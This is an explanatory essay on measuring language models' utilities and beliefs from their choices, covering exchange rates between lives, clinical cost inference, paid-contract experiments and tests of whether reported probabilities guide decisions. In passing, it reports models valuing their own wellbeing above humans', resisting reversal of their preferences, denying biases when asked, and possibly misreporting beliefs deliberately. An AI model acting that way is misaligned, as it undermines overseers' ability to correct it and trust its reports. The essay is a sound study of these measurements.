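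The same procedure supports many other measurements. Larger models had more similar utilities to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. On 150 proposals for US policy, most models clustered on the political left. More capable models assigned low utilities to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but they also assigned lower utilities to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed. The team also changed the utilities of Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%.

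### What the spacing means

Choices between sure outcomes, made without noise, determine only how the outcomes are ranked. The first version of *Utility Engineering* described the utility function as unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which would make the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities meaningful. Later versions correct this by allowing any transformation that preserves the ranking.

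The fitted utilities still have a definite spacing, which comes from the noise and the assumption that it follows a bell curve. Suppose we cube every draw of utility. Draws of 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 1 and 8, but their order doesn't change, so the language model makes the same choices with the same frequencies. The Thurstonian model excludes the cubed draws only because they no longer follow a bell curve.

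Utilities fitted to choices between sure outcomes can mispredict decisions under risk. Suppose a model picks $50 over nothing 98% of the time and $100 over $50 84% of the time, and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. The fitted utilities of nothing, $50 and $100 are then 0, 2 and 3. A coin flip between $100 and nothing has an expected utility of 1.5, so we would predict that the model prefers a sure $50, which has a utility of 2. But the model might value the coin flip and the $50 equally. The utility that governs its risk-taking would then put $50 halfway between nothing and $100, and no choice between sure sums of money would reveal the mismatch.

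Whether the two kinds of utility agree therefore has to be tested, and Mazeika and colleagues did this by adding lotteries to the list of outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, as they did for every other outcome, and compared it with the lottery's expected utility at the stated odds. The discrepancy shrank but did not disappear as models became more capable, and its size had a correlation of −87% with MMLU score. This is the best evidence that the spacing between utilities reflects more than noise, at least in stronger models, though it assumes that a model accepts the stated odds.

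A second experiment gave the model no probabilities. It compared the model's utility for "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the average of its utilities for victories by individual candidates. The discrepancy was again smaller in more capable models, and the team concluded that models estimate the probabilities themselves and include them in their utilities.

Computing that average, however, requires a probability for each candidate. The paper's first version, appendices included, gives no source for these probabilities, and the conclusion depends on them. Suppose only two Democrats could win, with utilities of 2 and 0, and the model's utility for a Democratic victory is 0.8. Assuming the two are equally likely gives an expected utility of 1.0 and an error of 0.2. Assuming the preferred candidate has a 40% chance gives an expected utility of 0.8 and no error. If the model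 reported the probabilities, a small error means that its choices agree with its reports. If the researchers chose them, a small error means that the model also shares the researchers' forecasts. Either way, this part of the study relies on assumed probabilities, not on choices alone.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The paper's best-known results are its exchange rates. The team wrote outcomes of the form "*N* units of *X*", such as a number of people from one country saved from terminal illness, and varied both the number and the country. For each country they fitted a curve to the utilities:

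U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which the two curves give equal utility. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and it valued lives in Nigeria, Pakistan and India even more highly. In a similar comparison of years of healthy life, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues call these biases morally concerning, and note that the same model may deny having them when asked directly.

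On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same utility, about 2.3 × *a*. If two countries have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate between them is exp(gap in *b* ÷ *a*). A rate of 10 therefore means that changing the country affects the choice as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten. That could happen because the country matters a great deal or because the number of lives hardly matters.

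Two models can both appear to trade ten lives for one but differ in how often they choose the favoured country when the numbers of lives are equal. With a slope of 0.5, a rate of 10 requires a utility gap of 1.15. If the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1, the model would then choose the favoured country about 87% of the time. With a slope of 0.1, the required gap is 0.23, and the model would choose the favoured country only 59% of the time.

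Very flat curves can produce absurd exchange rates. A chart in the first version of the paper included a rate of 6.4 × 10²¹ between the wellbeing of two individuals. With equal slopes, this would require a gap between the curves about fifty times as large as the slope, so the rate reflects the model's insensitivity to quantity more than its regard for either person. The team discarded entities whose utilities fitted the logarithmic curve badly, but this does not exclude nearly flat curves, which can fit very well.

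### Do the utilities contain beliefs?

No probabilities enter the Thurstonian fit, so the method looks free of assumptions about beliefs. The prompt, however, tells the model that the two options "describe observations about the state of the world" and asks which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. To answer, the model has to infer what the world would be like if the sentence were true. An expected-utility maximiser would value the sentence at

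V(sentence) = Σ P(s given the sentence) × u(s), summed over the possible states of the world *s*

The fit recovers V, and the beliefs are inside it. As with the diagnoses, many combinations of beliefs and utilities give the same V.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. The prompt sets no common baseline, so a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure. They conclude that utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable, but say they have seen little distortion in practice. However, the sentences given to a single model can also differ in how much they change its beliefs about the world.

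A critic who had rerun the team's code raised this objection to the exchange rates in a public discussion with the paper's first author. Suppose one sentence reports that a person in Nigeria was saved from malaria, and another reports the same of a person in the United States. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so the first sentence is mostly news that someone survived. The disease is so rare in the United States that the second sentence may point to an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian sentence even if it values the two lives equally.

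Suppose a saved life is worth 1 to the model in either country and an outbreak is worth −5. If the Nigerian sentence raises the probability of an outbreak by 1 percentage point and the American sentence raises it by 10 points, the sentences are worth 0.95 and 0.5 respectively. The choice-only method would correctly find that the model prefers the Nigerian sentence, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model values Nigerian lives more.

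The first author replied that the team meant to measure preferences between implied states, relative to whatever the model assumes by default. The actual prompts mentioned terminal illness, which occurs everywhere, so learning that some people in a country have it should change little. The team had also added that the people "would otherwise die", to keep differences in health care from affecting the answers, and the utilities barely changed. The critic answered that the published chart seemed to come from the wording without that phrase. In the critic's own runs, stating that the two outcomes were mutually exclusive had greatly narrowed the gaps between countries. The exchange ended without settling either point.

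The reply about terminal illness weakens the malaria example, but the team's precaution about health care shows that they too expected the sentences to carry information beyond the lives saved. The critic's reruns are stronger evidence than either argument, because a fixed difference in the value of lives should remain when the choice is stated more clearly. But the reruns don't prove that beliefs caused the gaps, because a plain choice between two groups of people may also prompt a model to treat them equally, as it was trained to.

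The first author added that the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering, and granted that a model has no single utility function. On this view, the one-letter answers reflect something like quick reactions, while answers given after reasoning reflect more considered values. Reasoning might also lead a model to discount what a sentence implies about the rest of the world, or to pay more attention to the number of lives. More attention to the number would steepen the curves and shrink the ratios even if the model's attitude to each country stayed the same. Later researchers have tested more widely whether such preferences stay the same when the questions are reworded.

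A model's beliefs can affect its choices even when the options are only about money. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years, and found that GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a payment falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. They read this as evidence of how the model weighs the future. But a perfectly patient agent would also prefer the earlier payment if it suspected the later one might never arrive. If it was also unsure how large that risk was, its choices could trace the same hyperbolic curve.

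## How are utilities derived once probabilities are assumed?

The assumed-probability method separates impatience from doubt about a delayed payment by assuming a probability that the payment arrives. If the analyst assumes a 90% chance, any reluctance to wait that the 10% risk of nonpayment can't explain must come from the agent's utilities. The inferred utilities therefore depend on how the analyst arrived at the 90%.

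### Sources of the probabilities

Studies of language models usually use the probabilities the model itself reports. Yamin and colleagues do this for diagnoses, and *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) does it for emergency triage, where a miss means failing to send someone to emergency care who needs it. That study also compared the already public triage decisions of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, with the trade-off between misses and false alarms implied by the probabilities of a different model, GPT-5-mini. Inferring a cost ratio from that comparison requires also assuming that the two systems judge patients alike.

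The assumed probabilities can also be true frequencies, if we assume that the decision maker's beliefs match them (rational expectations). Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analysed this case for human decision makers, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Under this assumption, the threshold rule uses the true risk at which the doctor starts treating to infer how bad the doctor considers a missed heart attack relative to an unnecessary treatment.

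Laidlaw and Russell worked out how many decisions the analyst needs. Halving the permitted error in the switching point roughly doubles the number, and so does halving the share of patients who lie close to that point. Small errors matter because a switching point of 0.15 gives a cost ratio of 5.7, while 0.25 gives a ratio of 3. No number of decisions is enough if every case is clear-cut. For example, any official would release a traveller whose perfectly accurate test came back negative, so the release reveals nothing about how that official weighs freedom against public health.

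Laidlaw and Russell extend their results to people who ignore part of the evidence but still pick the rule with the lowest true expected loss among the rules they consider. A model that overstates every patient's risk doesn't pick that rule, so the extension doesn't cover the error that matters most here.

The researcher can also guess the probabilities, for instance by treating two candidates as equally likely to win an election. A guess can enter less visibly through a statistical prior, the range of values that the researcher considers plausible before seeing any data. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) supplied no probabilities and fitted beliefs and utilities together to simulated choices. The choices barely narrowed the estimates, as the rescaling argument would suggest, and when choices add so little, the estimates depend mostly on the prior.

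### Solving for the costs

Human subjects' choices can change once someone has asked what they believe. To avoid this problem with language models, Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. A model starts each conversation with no memory of the last, so the probability it reported can't influence its diagnosis.

The next step is to fit the costs. The arithmetic is easiest with deferral left out. Let *m* be the cost of a miss, *f* the cost of a false alarm and *p* the probability of illness. Diagnosing illness has an expected loss of (1 − p) × f, and diagnosing health has one of p × m. Under the logit formula, the difference between them is the log-odds of diagnosing illness, the natural logarithm of the odds:

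log-odds of diagnosing illness = p × m − (1 − p) × f

Suppose that a model reports a probability of 0.2 for one group of patients and diagnoses illness in 27% of them, which is a log-odds of −1. For another group it reports 0.6 and diagnoses illness in 88%, a log-odds of 2. This gives two equations:

0.2m − 0.8f = −1

0.6m − 0.4f = 2

Multiplying the first equation by 3 gives 0.6m − 2.4f = −3. Subtracting that from the second leaves 2f = 5, so the disutility is 2.5 for a false alarm and 5 for a miss, a miss-to-false-alarm ratio of 2.

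Real data contain many different probabilities, and no pair of costs satisfies all the equations exactly. Yamin and colleagues therefore use maximum likelihood. For any proposed costs, the logit formula gives each observed decision a probability. If the model diagnosed illness in a patient whose probability of illness was 0.6, costs of 5 and 2.5 give that decision a probability of 88%, while equal costs of 2.5 give it 62%. They multiply these probabilities across all the decisions and search for the costs that make the product largest.

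Now suppose the model reported 0.2 and 0.6 but acted on beliefs of 0.1 and 0.4. The choices are the same, but the equations become:

0.1m − 0.9f = −1

0.4m − 0.6f = 2

The solution is 8 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm, a ratio of 4. An analyst who trusted the reports would estimate the model's aversion to misses at half its actual strength.

Testing the model on more patients might not reveal the mistake. With the first pair of costs, the log-odds follow the straight line 7.5p − 2.5, where p is the reported probability. Suppose the model's belief is three-quarters of its report, minus 0.05, which turns 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.6 into 0.4. Applying the second pair of costs to those beliefs gives the same line. For example, when the model reports 0.4, its belief is 0.25, and under both accounts it diagnoses illness 62% of the time. Other distortions would produce a curve instead of a line. The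 analyst could then notice a poor fit, but could not tell whether the reports or the assumption about noise caused it.

### The clinical experiments

Yamin and colleagues applied the full method, including deferral, to four tasks. The heart disease records came from electrocardiograms at Columbia University Medical Center, and the diabetes records came from a large US health survey. For fever and infant crying, a pediatrician had specified how symptoms and conditions depend on one another. The researchers could calculate a true probability for each patient in all four tasks. They tested four models, counting GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings as two. In their companion study of the same tasks, Yamin and colleagues sampled 200 patients per task and asked each question five times.

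The team also asked each model to state the costs, once for the task in general and once for particular patients. They then calculated the best action for each patient, given the model's reported probability and a set of costs, and counted how often the model had chosen it. They fitted the costs again in two further conditions, where the decision prompt included either the probability the model had reported earlier or the true one.

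| Share of decisions matched | Costs stated for the task | Costs stated per patient | Fitted costs, no probability shown | Fitted costs, own report shown | Fitted costs, true probability shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

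In the baseline condition, where the prompt included no probability, the fitted costs matched 61 to 82% of decisions, while the costs the models stated matched 24 to 60%.

Showing the models a probability changed their fitted costs. The models deferred less, so the estimated cost of a deferral rose relative to that of a false alarm. This happened even when the probability was the model's own estimate. If the model had already been acting on that estimate, with stable costs, seeing it should have made no difference. The costs may depend on how the prompt presents the uncertainty, as Yamin and colleagues conclude, or the baseline decisions may have been based on some other belief.

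Part of the new decisiveness may come from the sample answer that ends each decision prompt to show the format. In the baseline prompt, the sample shows a model that can't decide, which counts as a deferral. In the prompts with a probability, it shows a model that can decide, and language models tend to follow the examples they see. Running every condition with the same sample would settle whether the sample has this effect.

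### How much the match rates show

Yamin and colleagues describe no separate set of decisions for testing, so the costs appear to have been scored on the same decisions they were fitted to, which would give them an advantage. That advantage is probably small, because a procedure that fits only three costs has little room to overfit hundreds of decisions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to models' choices between pairs of outcomes and predicted, on average, 94% of the choices it held out. The tasks are too different for that figure to be a fair benchmark for the diagnoses.

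Near-constant deferral is a bigger problem. Yamin and colleagues found that some models almost always deferred in the baseline condition, which pushes the fitted cost of deferral towards zero. Suppose a model defers 986 times out of 1,000. If the fitted cost of deferral is low enough, the fit will predict deferral every time and match 98.6% of the decisions, whether a miss is assumed to be twice or twenty times as bad as a false alarm. Only the other 14 decisions help estimate that ratio.

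GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6% on the diabetes task, but its stated costs matched none of its decisions. Deferring almost every time would produce both figures if the stated costs made deferral a poor choice for every patient. Diabetes had the highest baseline match rate for three of the four models. Leaving out diabetes lowers the average from 82% to 77% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and from 73% to 66% for DeepSeek-R1.

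Overall, Llama's fitted costs matched barely more of its decisions than its stated costs did, and that lead comes entirely from diabetes. In the other three tasks, the costs Llama stated for individual patients matched more of its decisions than the fitted costs did (68% against 50% in heart disease). This is possible because the stated costs can change from patient to patient. Also, maximum likelihood selects the costs that make the decisions most probable, and when a model chooses erratically, these may not be the costs that match the most decisions. Llama's fitted costs are therefore a weak description of its decisions.

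Yamin and colleagues take the mismatch between stated and inferred costs as evidence that models can't describe the costs behind their decisions. But they asked the models what the relative costs *should* be in a clinical decision system. A doctor could answer that question from a textbook while knowing that she defers more often than the textbook recommends. To test self-knowledge, one would have to ask the model which costs its own decisions reflect.

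The comparison also does not show that supplying probabilities works better than leaving them out. The team contrasts its approach with *Utility Engineering*, but its experiments compare the fitted costs with the costs a model states, not with utilities fitted by the choice-only method. The simplest choice-only baseline would give each action one fixed value for all patients, so it would always predict the model's most common action. Where a model nearly always defers, this baseline would match as many decisions as the fitted costs do, without using any probabilities. The difference in accuracy between the baseline and the fitted costs would measure how much the assumed probabilities contribute.

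### Predicting what a prompt will do

If a model's beliefs and the losses it assigns to outcomes are separate parts of its decision making, changing one should not change the other, and an analyst should be able to predict the effect on its decisions. Yamin and colleagues tested this with two kinds of prompt. One specified the loss the model should assign to a miss, a false alarm and a deferral. The other gave the patient's true probability of illness.

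Cost prompts usually moved the fitted ratios in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. The ratios moved the wrong way in an eighth of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in a quarter with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 did worst. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that err because they weren't given the costs from models that were given the costs but fail to use them. Ratios that move the wrong way after a cost prompt are a failure of the second kind.

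To measure a prompt's effect, the researchers took a set of target costs, added up the losses from the model's decisions given the patients' true conditions, and calculated the percentage by which the prompt reduced the total. They compared this reduction with the one expected from a perfectly rational agent with particular beliefs and costs.

| Prompt | What the prediction assumes after the prompt | Correlation with the actual effect |
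|---|---|---|
| Costs | The costs given in the prompt, and the model's reported probabilities | .56 |
| Costs | Costs fitted to the new decisions, and the model's reported probabilities | .91 |
| Probability | The true probabilities, and the original fitted costs | −.26 |
| Probability | The true probabilities, and costs fitted to the new decisions | .75 |

The analyst can calculate the predictions behind the .91 and .75 only after seeing the decisions whose effect they are supposed to predict, so these figures show only that a change in costs summarises the new behaviour well. For the cost prompts this is informative, because the summary works without any change in the reported probabilities.

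Models whose fitted costs predicted a larger gain from adopting the target costs did tend to gain more. The correlation was .56, so the predictions account for about a third of the variation in the results.

The forecast for probability prompts failed. If the fitted costs were a fixed feature of the model, giving it better probabilities should have helped most where its own did the most harm. The results show no sign of this positive relation. The −.26 is not strong evidence of the reverse, because the four models and four tasks yield only sixteen sets of decisions after a probability prompt, which the team scored under several target costs. Giving a model probabilities appears to change how it weighs the errors too, although the different sample answers could also have contributed.

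### Random errors and consistent ones

Because reported probabilities may be wrong, Yamin and colleagues tested how much errors in them would change the fitted costs. They added random noise to the reports, typically shifting them by about 10%, and refitted the costs. The median change in the baseline cost ratios was at most 2.5%. Replacing each report with the average of five reports changed the ratios by less than 2%.

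These checks are useful because the reports vary. When the researchers repeated the same question, a model's answers typically differed by about 0.1, roughly twice the standard deviation of the noise behind the 10% figure. The averages of five address this variation more directly.

Averaging five reports largely cancels random errors, since some reports are too high and others too low, but it doesn't help if all five are too high. In the worked example, lowering the probabilities from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.1 and 0.4 doubled the cost ratio.

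In another check, which comes closer to testing for bias, the team asked for the probability again with a list of costs in the prompt, in case knowing the stakes distorted the model's answer. The reported probabilities changed by 0.11 to 0.22, depending on the model. The resulting ratios of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm differed by a median of 0.12 to 0.20 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 0.59 for Llama. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 results are reassuring about this one source of distortion, but they can't rule out a bias that affects both sets of reports equally, such as a general tendency to overstate the probability of illness. A direct test would shift all the reported probabilities up or down together and measure how much the ratios change.

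### Models that accept or decline paid work

Consistent bias is a practical concern because language models' tendency to overestimate their own abilities is well documented. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and every model overestimated its success rate.

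Barkan and colleagues then turned the tasks into contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code was correct and lost $1 if it was incorrect. Declining earned nothing. Each model saw nine contracts in a row and learned the result of each one it accepted. The researchers chose tasks that either all or none of the original models could solve, and mixed them so that the chance of success was 50%. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before estimating its chances.

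For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and its decision. Barkan and colleagues sorted the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, and looked for the stated probability above which it accepted. At that threshold, an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between accepting and declining. If the threshold is *p* and the agent has *w* dollars, then

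p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the thresholds then give the utility of every other amount one step at a time. Suppose the threshold is always 0.65. With no money yet, 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × u(−1) = 0, so losing a dollar has a utility of −1.86. With one dollar in hand, 0.65 × u(2) + 0.35 × 0 = 1, so two dollars have a utility of 1.54. The agent is cautious, since the second dollar adds only 0.54 and, starting from zero, losing a dollar lowers utility almost twice as much as gaining one raises it.

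The thresholds accounted for nearly all the models' decisions, and every model's inferred utility rose with its wealth. The inferred utilities were all risk-averse, though most were less so once the model had lost more than $2. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated probabilities, and that the models earned less than they could have because those probabilities were too high.

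Several features of the experiment make the fit look better than it is. The researchers chose each threshold to match the same decisions they then scored it on. They also averaged the match rate across levels of wealth, and some levels contain very few decisions. For instance, only two of the 512 contract sequences could leave a model $8 ahead before the last contract, and a threshold will easily fit two decisions. A model that accepts nearly everything also scores well, because a threshold near zero predicts acceptance every time, just as a low penalty for deferring predicts deferral in the clinical tasks.

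The models also gave the probability before the decision in the same reply. A model that has just written "30%" may decline because that is consistent with the number. Eliciting the two in separate conversations, as in the clinical experiments, removes this influence but makes it less certain that the reported number played any part in the decision.

The prompt may account for some of the caution. It set the goal of maximising profit, for which the right threshold is a 50% chance of success, but it also instructed the models to decline any contract on which they were not confident of succeeding, and to be more judicious after a failure. A model that accepts a contract only when its chance of success is at least 65% could be following those instructions.

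Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the probability a model reports may differ from the one that guides its decision, but they take the good fit as a sign that the models report their confidence reliably. The fit shows only that the reports rank the contracts in the right order. If a model inflated every probability by the same rule, it would still accept the contracts it rated highest, and a threshold would still separate them from the rest. Inflated reports would raise that threshold, however, and the inferred attitude to risk depends on its level.

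After a few contracts, for example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, although the probabilities it stated had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong risk aversion. But the model's failures may have lowered the probabilities it acted on more than the ones it reported. If so, the model had learned something about its abilities, and their method wrongly counted the effect of that learning as a dislike of losing money.

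### How the attitude to risk can reverse

Suppose, for illustration, that a model accepts a contract only when it states a probability of success above 0.65, but succeeds on just 45% of the contracts at that threshold. An analyst who puts the stated probability into the equation finds the cautious agent described above, while one who uses the true success rate of 0.45 finds the opposite.

| Probability assumed at the threshold | Utility of losing $1 | Utility added by the second dollar | Apparent attitude |
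|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65, as the model states | −1.86 | 0.54 | Cautious: turns down bets that would pay on average |
| 0.45, the true success rate | −0.82 | 1.22 | Reckless: takes bets that lose 10 cents on average |

The two analysts draw different conclusions from the same decisions. The first concludes that the model overestimates its abilities and is risk-averse, so a developer should correct its overconfidence. The second concludes that the model estimates its odds accurately and is risk-seeking, so improving its estimates of its abilities would not make it more cautious.

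There is some reason to attribute the models' bad bets to overconfidence rather than a taste for gambling. The models also overestimated their success when Barkan and colleagues asked only for a prediction and offered no contract. Overconfidence would explain these predictions too, but a taste for gambling would not. This supports using the stated probability to decide whether the model is cautious or reckless, although the exact degree of caution is still uncertain.

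The example's 20-point gap is realistic for newer models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line computing tasks before acting. The least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 to 41.

Even the right probabilities would not guarantee a meaningful utility function. In the contract experiment, a success always earned $1 and a failure always cost $1, so it could not show whether the models' thresholds respond to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) let models abstain on very hard exam questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100. The models abstained about as often at high penalties as at low ones, and scored far lower than they would have by abstaining whenever their stated confidence was too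 low.

Suppose such a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds 0.65, and a right answer earns one point. If a wrong answer loses one point, the equation implies that losing one point is 1.86 times as bad as gaining one is good. If a wrong answer loses 100 points, the same threshold implies that losing 100 points is still only 1.86 times as bad as gaining one is good. It is much more likely that the model paid little attention to the penalty than that it was indifferent between losing one point and losing 100. An experiment with a single penalty would not have revealed this, because the resulting utility function would have looked sensible.

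True frequencies are still useful for describing how a model's decisions trade missed illnesses against false alarms among a hospital's own patients. The hospital can calculate the relative weight of the two errors from the true risk at which the model switches decisions, whatever the model believes. But it could not use that weight to predict what the model would do with better information. If the model had been overstating the risk and weighing both errors equally, it would switch at a true risk of 50% once its beliefs were correct, and would start to miss patients it now catches.

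## Are a model's reported probabilities the ones it acts on?

A hospital needs to know the beliefs behind a model's current decisions to predict how the model would act on better information. The probabilities the model reports are usually taken to be those beliefs. Yamin and colleagues devised two tests of this assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Neither test requires knowing the model's utilities, so an analyst can run both before fitting a cost ratio.

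### Does the decision give away more than the report?

If a model acts on the probabilities it reports, its decision should not help us predict whether a patient is ill once we know the probability it reported. Suppose a model reports 0.3 for 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. It diagnoses 40 of them as ill, and 18 of those 40 (45%) are ill. It calls the other 60 healthy, and 12 of those (20%) are ill. The reports are right on average, but the patients the model calls ill are more likely to be ill than those it calls healthy. The model must have used signs of illness that its reports left out, so it fails this test.

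An agent that acted on its reported probabilities would pass this test. Its expected utilities would depend on a patient's record only through the reported probability, so two patients with the same reported probability would have the same chance of receiving each diagnosis. Any remaining variation in its diagnoses would be noise, unrelated to who is ill. If the model in the example had worked this way, about 30% of the patients in each group would have been ill.

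This reasoning assumes that utilities depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. But a model might consider a missed illness worse in older patients. It could honestly report a 0.3 probability of illness for both a young patient and an old one, yet diagnose illness more readily in the old one. If it also underestimates the risk in older patients, its diagnoses will carry information about illness that its reported probabilities lack, and it will fail the test despite reporting honestly. Yamin and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish this model, whose values vary with the patient's age, from one that knows more than it reports, and they choose to count the extra information as belief.

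Random error in the reports has a similar effect. If a model believes the probability is 0.2 for one patient and 0.4 for another but reports 0.3 for both, its decisions about them will still tend to differ. A small failure may therefore mean only that the model reports its beliefs imprecisely.

### Do choices move with the report?

The second test is whether choices shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill as the reported probability of illness rises. Suppose the model can't defer, and it diagnoses illness in 20% of the patients for whom it reports about 0.2, in 70% of those at 0.5, and in 40% of those at 0.8. No utilities can explain this. If the model gains more from diagnosing illness when the patient is ill, the share shouldn't fall from 70% to 40%, and if it gains less, the share shouldn't rise from 20% to 70%.

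Deferral complicates matters, because a sensible model may defer more often as the probability rises from low to middling, then less often as it rises further. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a number *d*, its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 4 and a deferral costs the same either way, then *d* is 1 for diagnosing illness, 0 for deferring and −4 for diagnosing health. The average *d* of the model's choices must never fall as the reported probability rises:

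Σ q(a,p) × d(a) ≤ Σ q(a,p′) × d(a) whenever p < p′

Here q(a,p) is the share of patients with reported probability *p* for whom the model picks action *a*, and the sums run over the actions. The analyst doesn't know the model's utilities, so a computer searches for values of *d* that satisfy the rule, and the model fails only if none exist.

This makes the test lenient. A model that diagnosed illness less often as its reported probability of illness rose would pass, because the search would assign it a preference for calling ill patients healthy.

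### What a pass establishes

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for the data to be consistent with some near-rational agent whose beliefs are the reported probabilities. Such an agent chooses its probability of taking each action to maximise expected utility minus a penalty, which can represent noise or a pull towards some default behaviour. The logit formula is a special case. If a model fails either condition, no utilities can reconcile its reports with its actions. If it passes both, at least one set of utilities can reconcile them, so no other test that uses only reports, actions and outcomes could reveal a mismatch.

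A model can pass both tests and still misreport its beliefs, as does the earlier model that acted on beliefs of 0.1 and 0.4 but reported 0.2 and 0.6. Each of its reports corresponds to exactly one belief, so its decisions add no information beyond the reports, and the higher report still goes with the higher belief. Yet trusting those reports would halve the estimated cost ratio. A model that deliberately distorted every probability by such a rule would also pass, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deception.

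A model can also pass the first test simply because its reports are accurate. Once we know a patient's true risk given everything in the record, neither the record nor a decision based on it helps us predict illness any better. A model that reported true risks would therefore pass even if it ignored them and diagnosed illness in everyone over 50. Because illness becomes more common with age, the model might pass the second test as well. To show that the belief drives the decision, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the decision changes too, as Kumaran and colleagues did with the confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B.

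### Results on the four clinical tasks

The team applied the tests to the same four models and four clinical tasks as before, using 200 cases per task and asking each question five times.

All 16 model-task pairs failed the first test. To measure how much information the reported probabilities left out, the researchers predicted illness from those probabilities alone, then from the probabilities and the decisions together, and compared the squared errors.

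| Model | Error removed by adding the decision, average of four tasks | The same for heart disease | Tasks that clearly pass the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 18% | 2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 22% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 15% | 2 |

The gaps are small on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, but on the heart disease task every model's decisions revealed a good deal that its reports did not. Adding the decision clearly improved the prediction in eight of the 16 pairings. The researchers also rescaled the reports to match the observed frequencies of illness, and the failures remained. That makes sense, because rescaling can correct numbers that are too high or too low but can't restore missing information.

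On the second test, nine of the 16 pairings clearly passed, six were borderline, and Llama failed on fever. Four of the six borderline results come from diabetes, where some models nearly always deferred. A decision that hardly ever varies can't track the reported probability or reveal hidden information, so GPT-5 with minimal reasoning's tiny gap on diabetes in the first test is weak evidence of the quality of its reports.

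The team also told the models that it would score their probabilities by squared error, a rule under which an honest report is the best strategy. A model with a settled belief should give the same number whether or not it is told this. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the reports changed by about as much as they vary when the same question is repeated. Llama's changed by about 0.22, more than twice their usual variation.

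### Accuracy, consistency and guidance of action

A model's reported probabilities are accurate if they match how often things happen, such as a report of 0.30 for a patient whose true risk of illness is 0.30. They are consistent if together they obey the rules of probability, and they guide action if the model's decisions depend on them.

| Reported chance of illness | Reported chance of health | How the model decides | What the reports have |
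|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.68 | Tosses a coin | Accuracy, very nearly, but the two numbers don't add up to 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Tosses a coin | Consistency |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Follows the first number | Guidance of action |

The assumed-probability method requires only that the model act on the probability the analyst uses, even if that probability is wrong. For a model like the one in the last row, an analyst could recover the cost ratio from the 0.80.

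Yamin and colleagues checked consistency by asking how a model's estimate would change with a detail they had withheld from it. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.30 chance of heart disease. It also gives a chance of 0.60 if a certain heart tracing is abnormal and 0.10 if it is normal, and assigns each result a probability of 0.5. To be consistent with these estimates, the first should have been 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35. The models' errors on such checks were typically much larger than those of a standard statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. No model was the most consistent throughout, and models that did well on the two tests of decisions did not always do well on this one.

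Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths had found that language models' probability judgments are incoherent, as people's are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the incoherence in money. They treated each reported probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by buying and selling at those prices. In one case, a model gave a stock's return a 0.4000 probability of falling in one range, 0.3833 of falling in the next, and 0.8167 of falling in either. A trader could buy the first two bets for 0.7833 and sell the third for 0.8167. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the trader keeps 0.0334, about 1.1% of the total amount staked.

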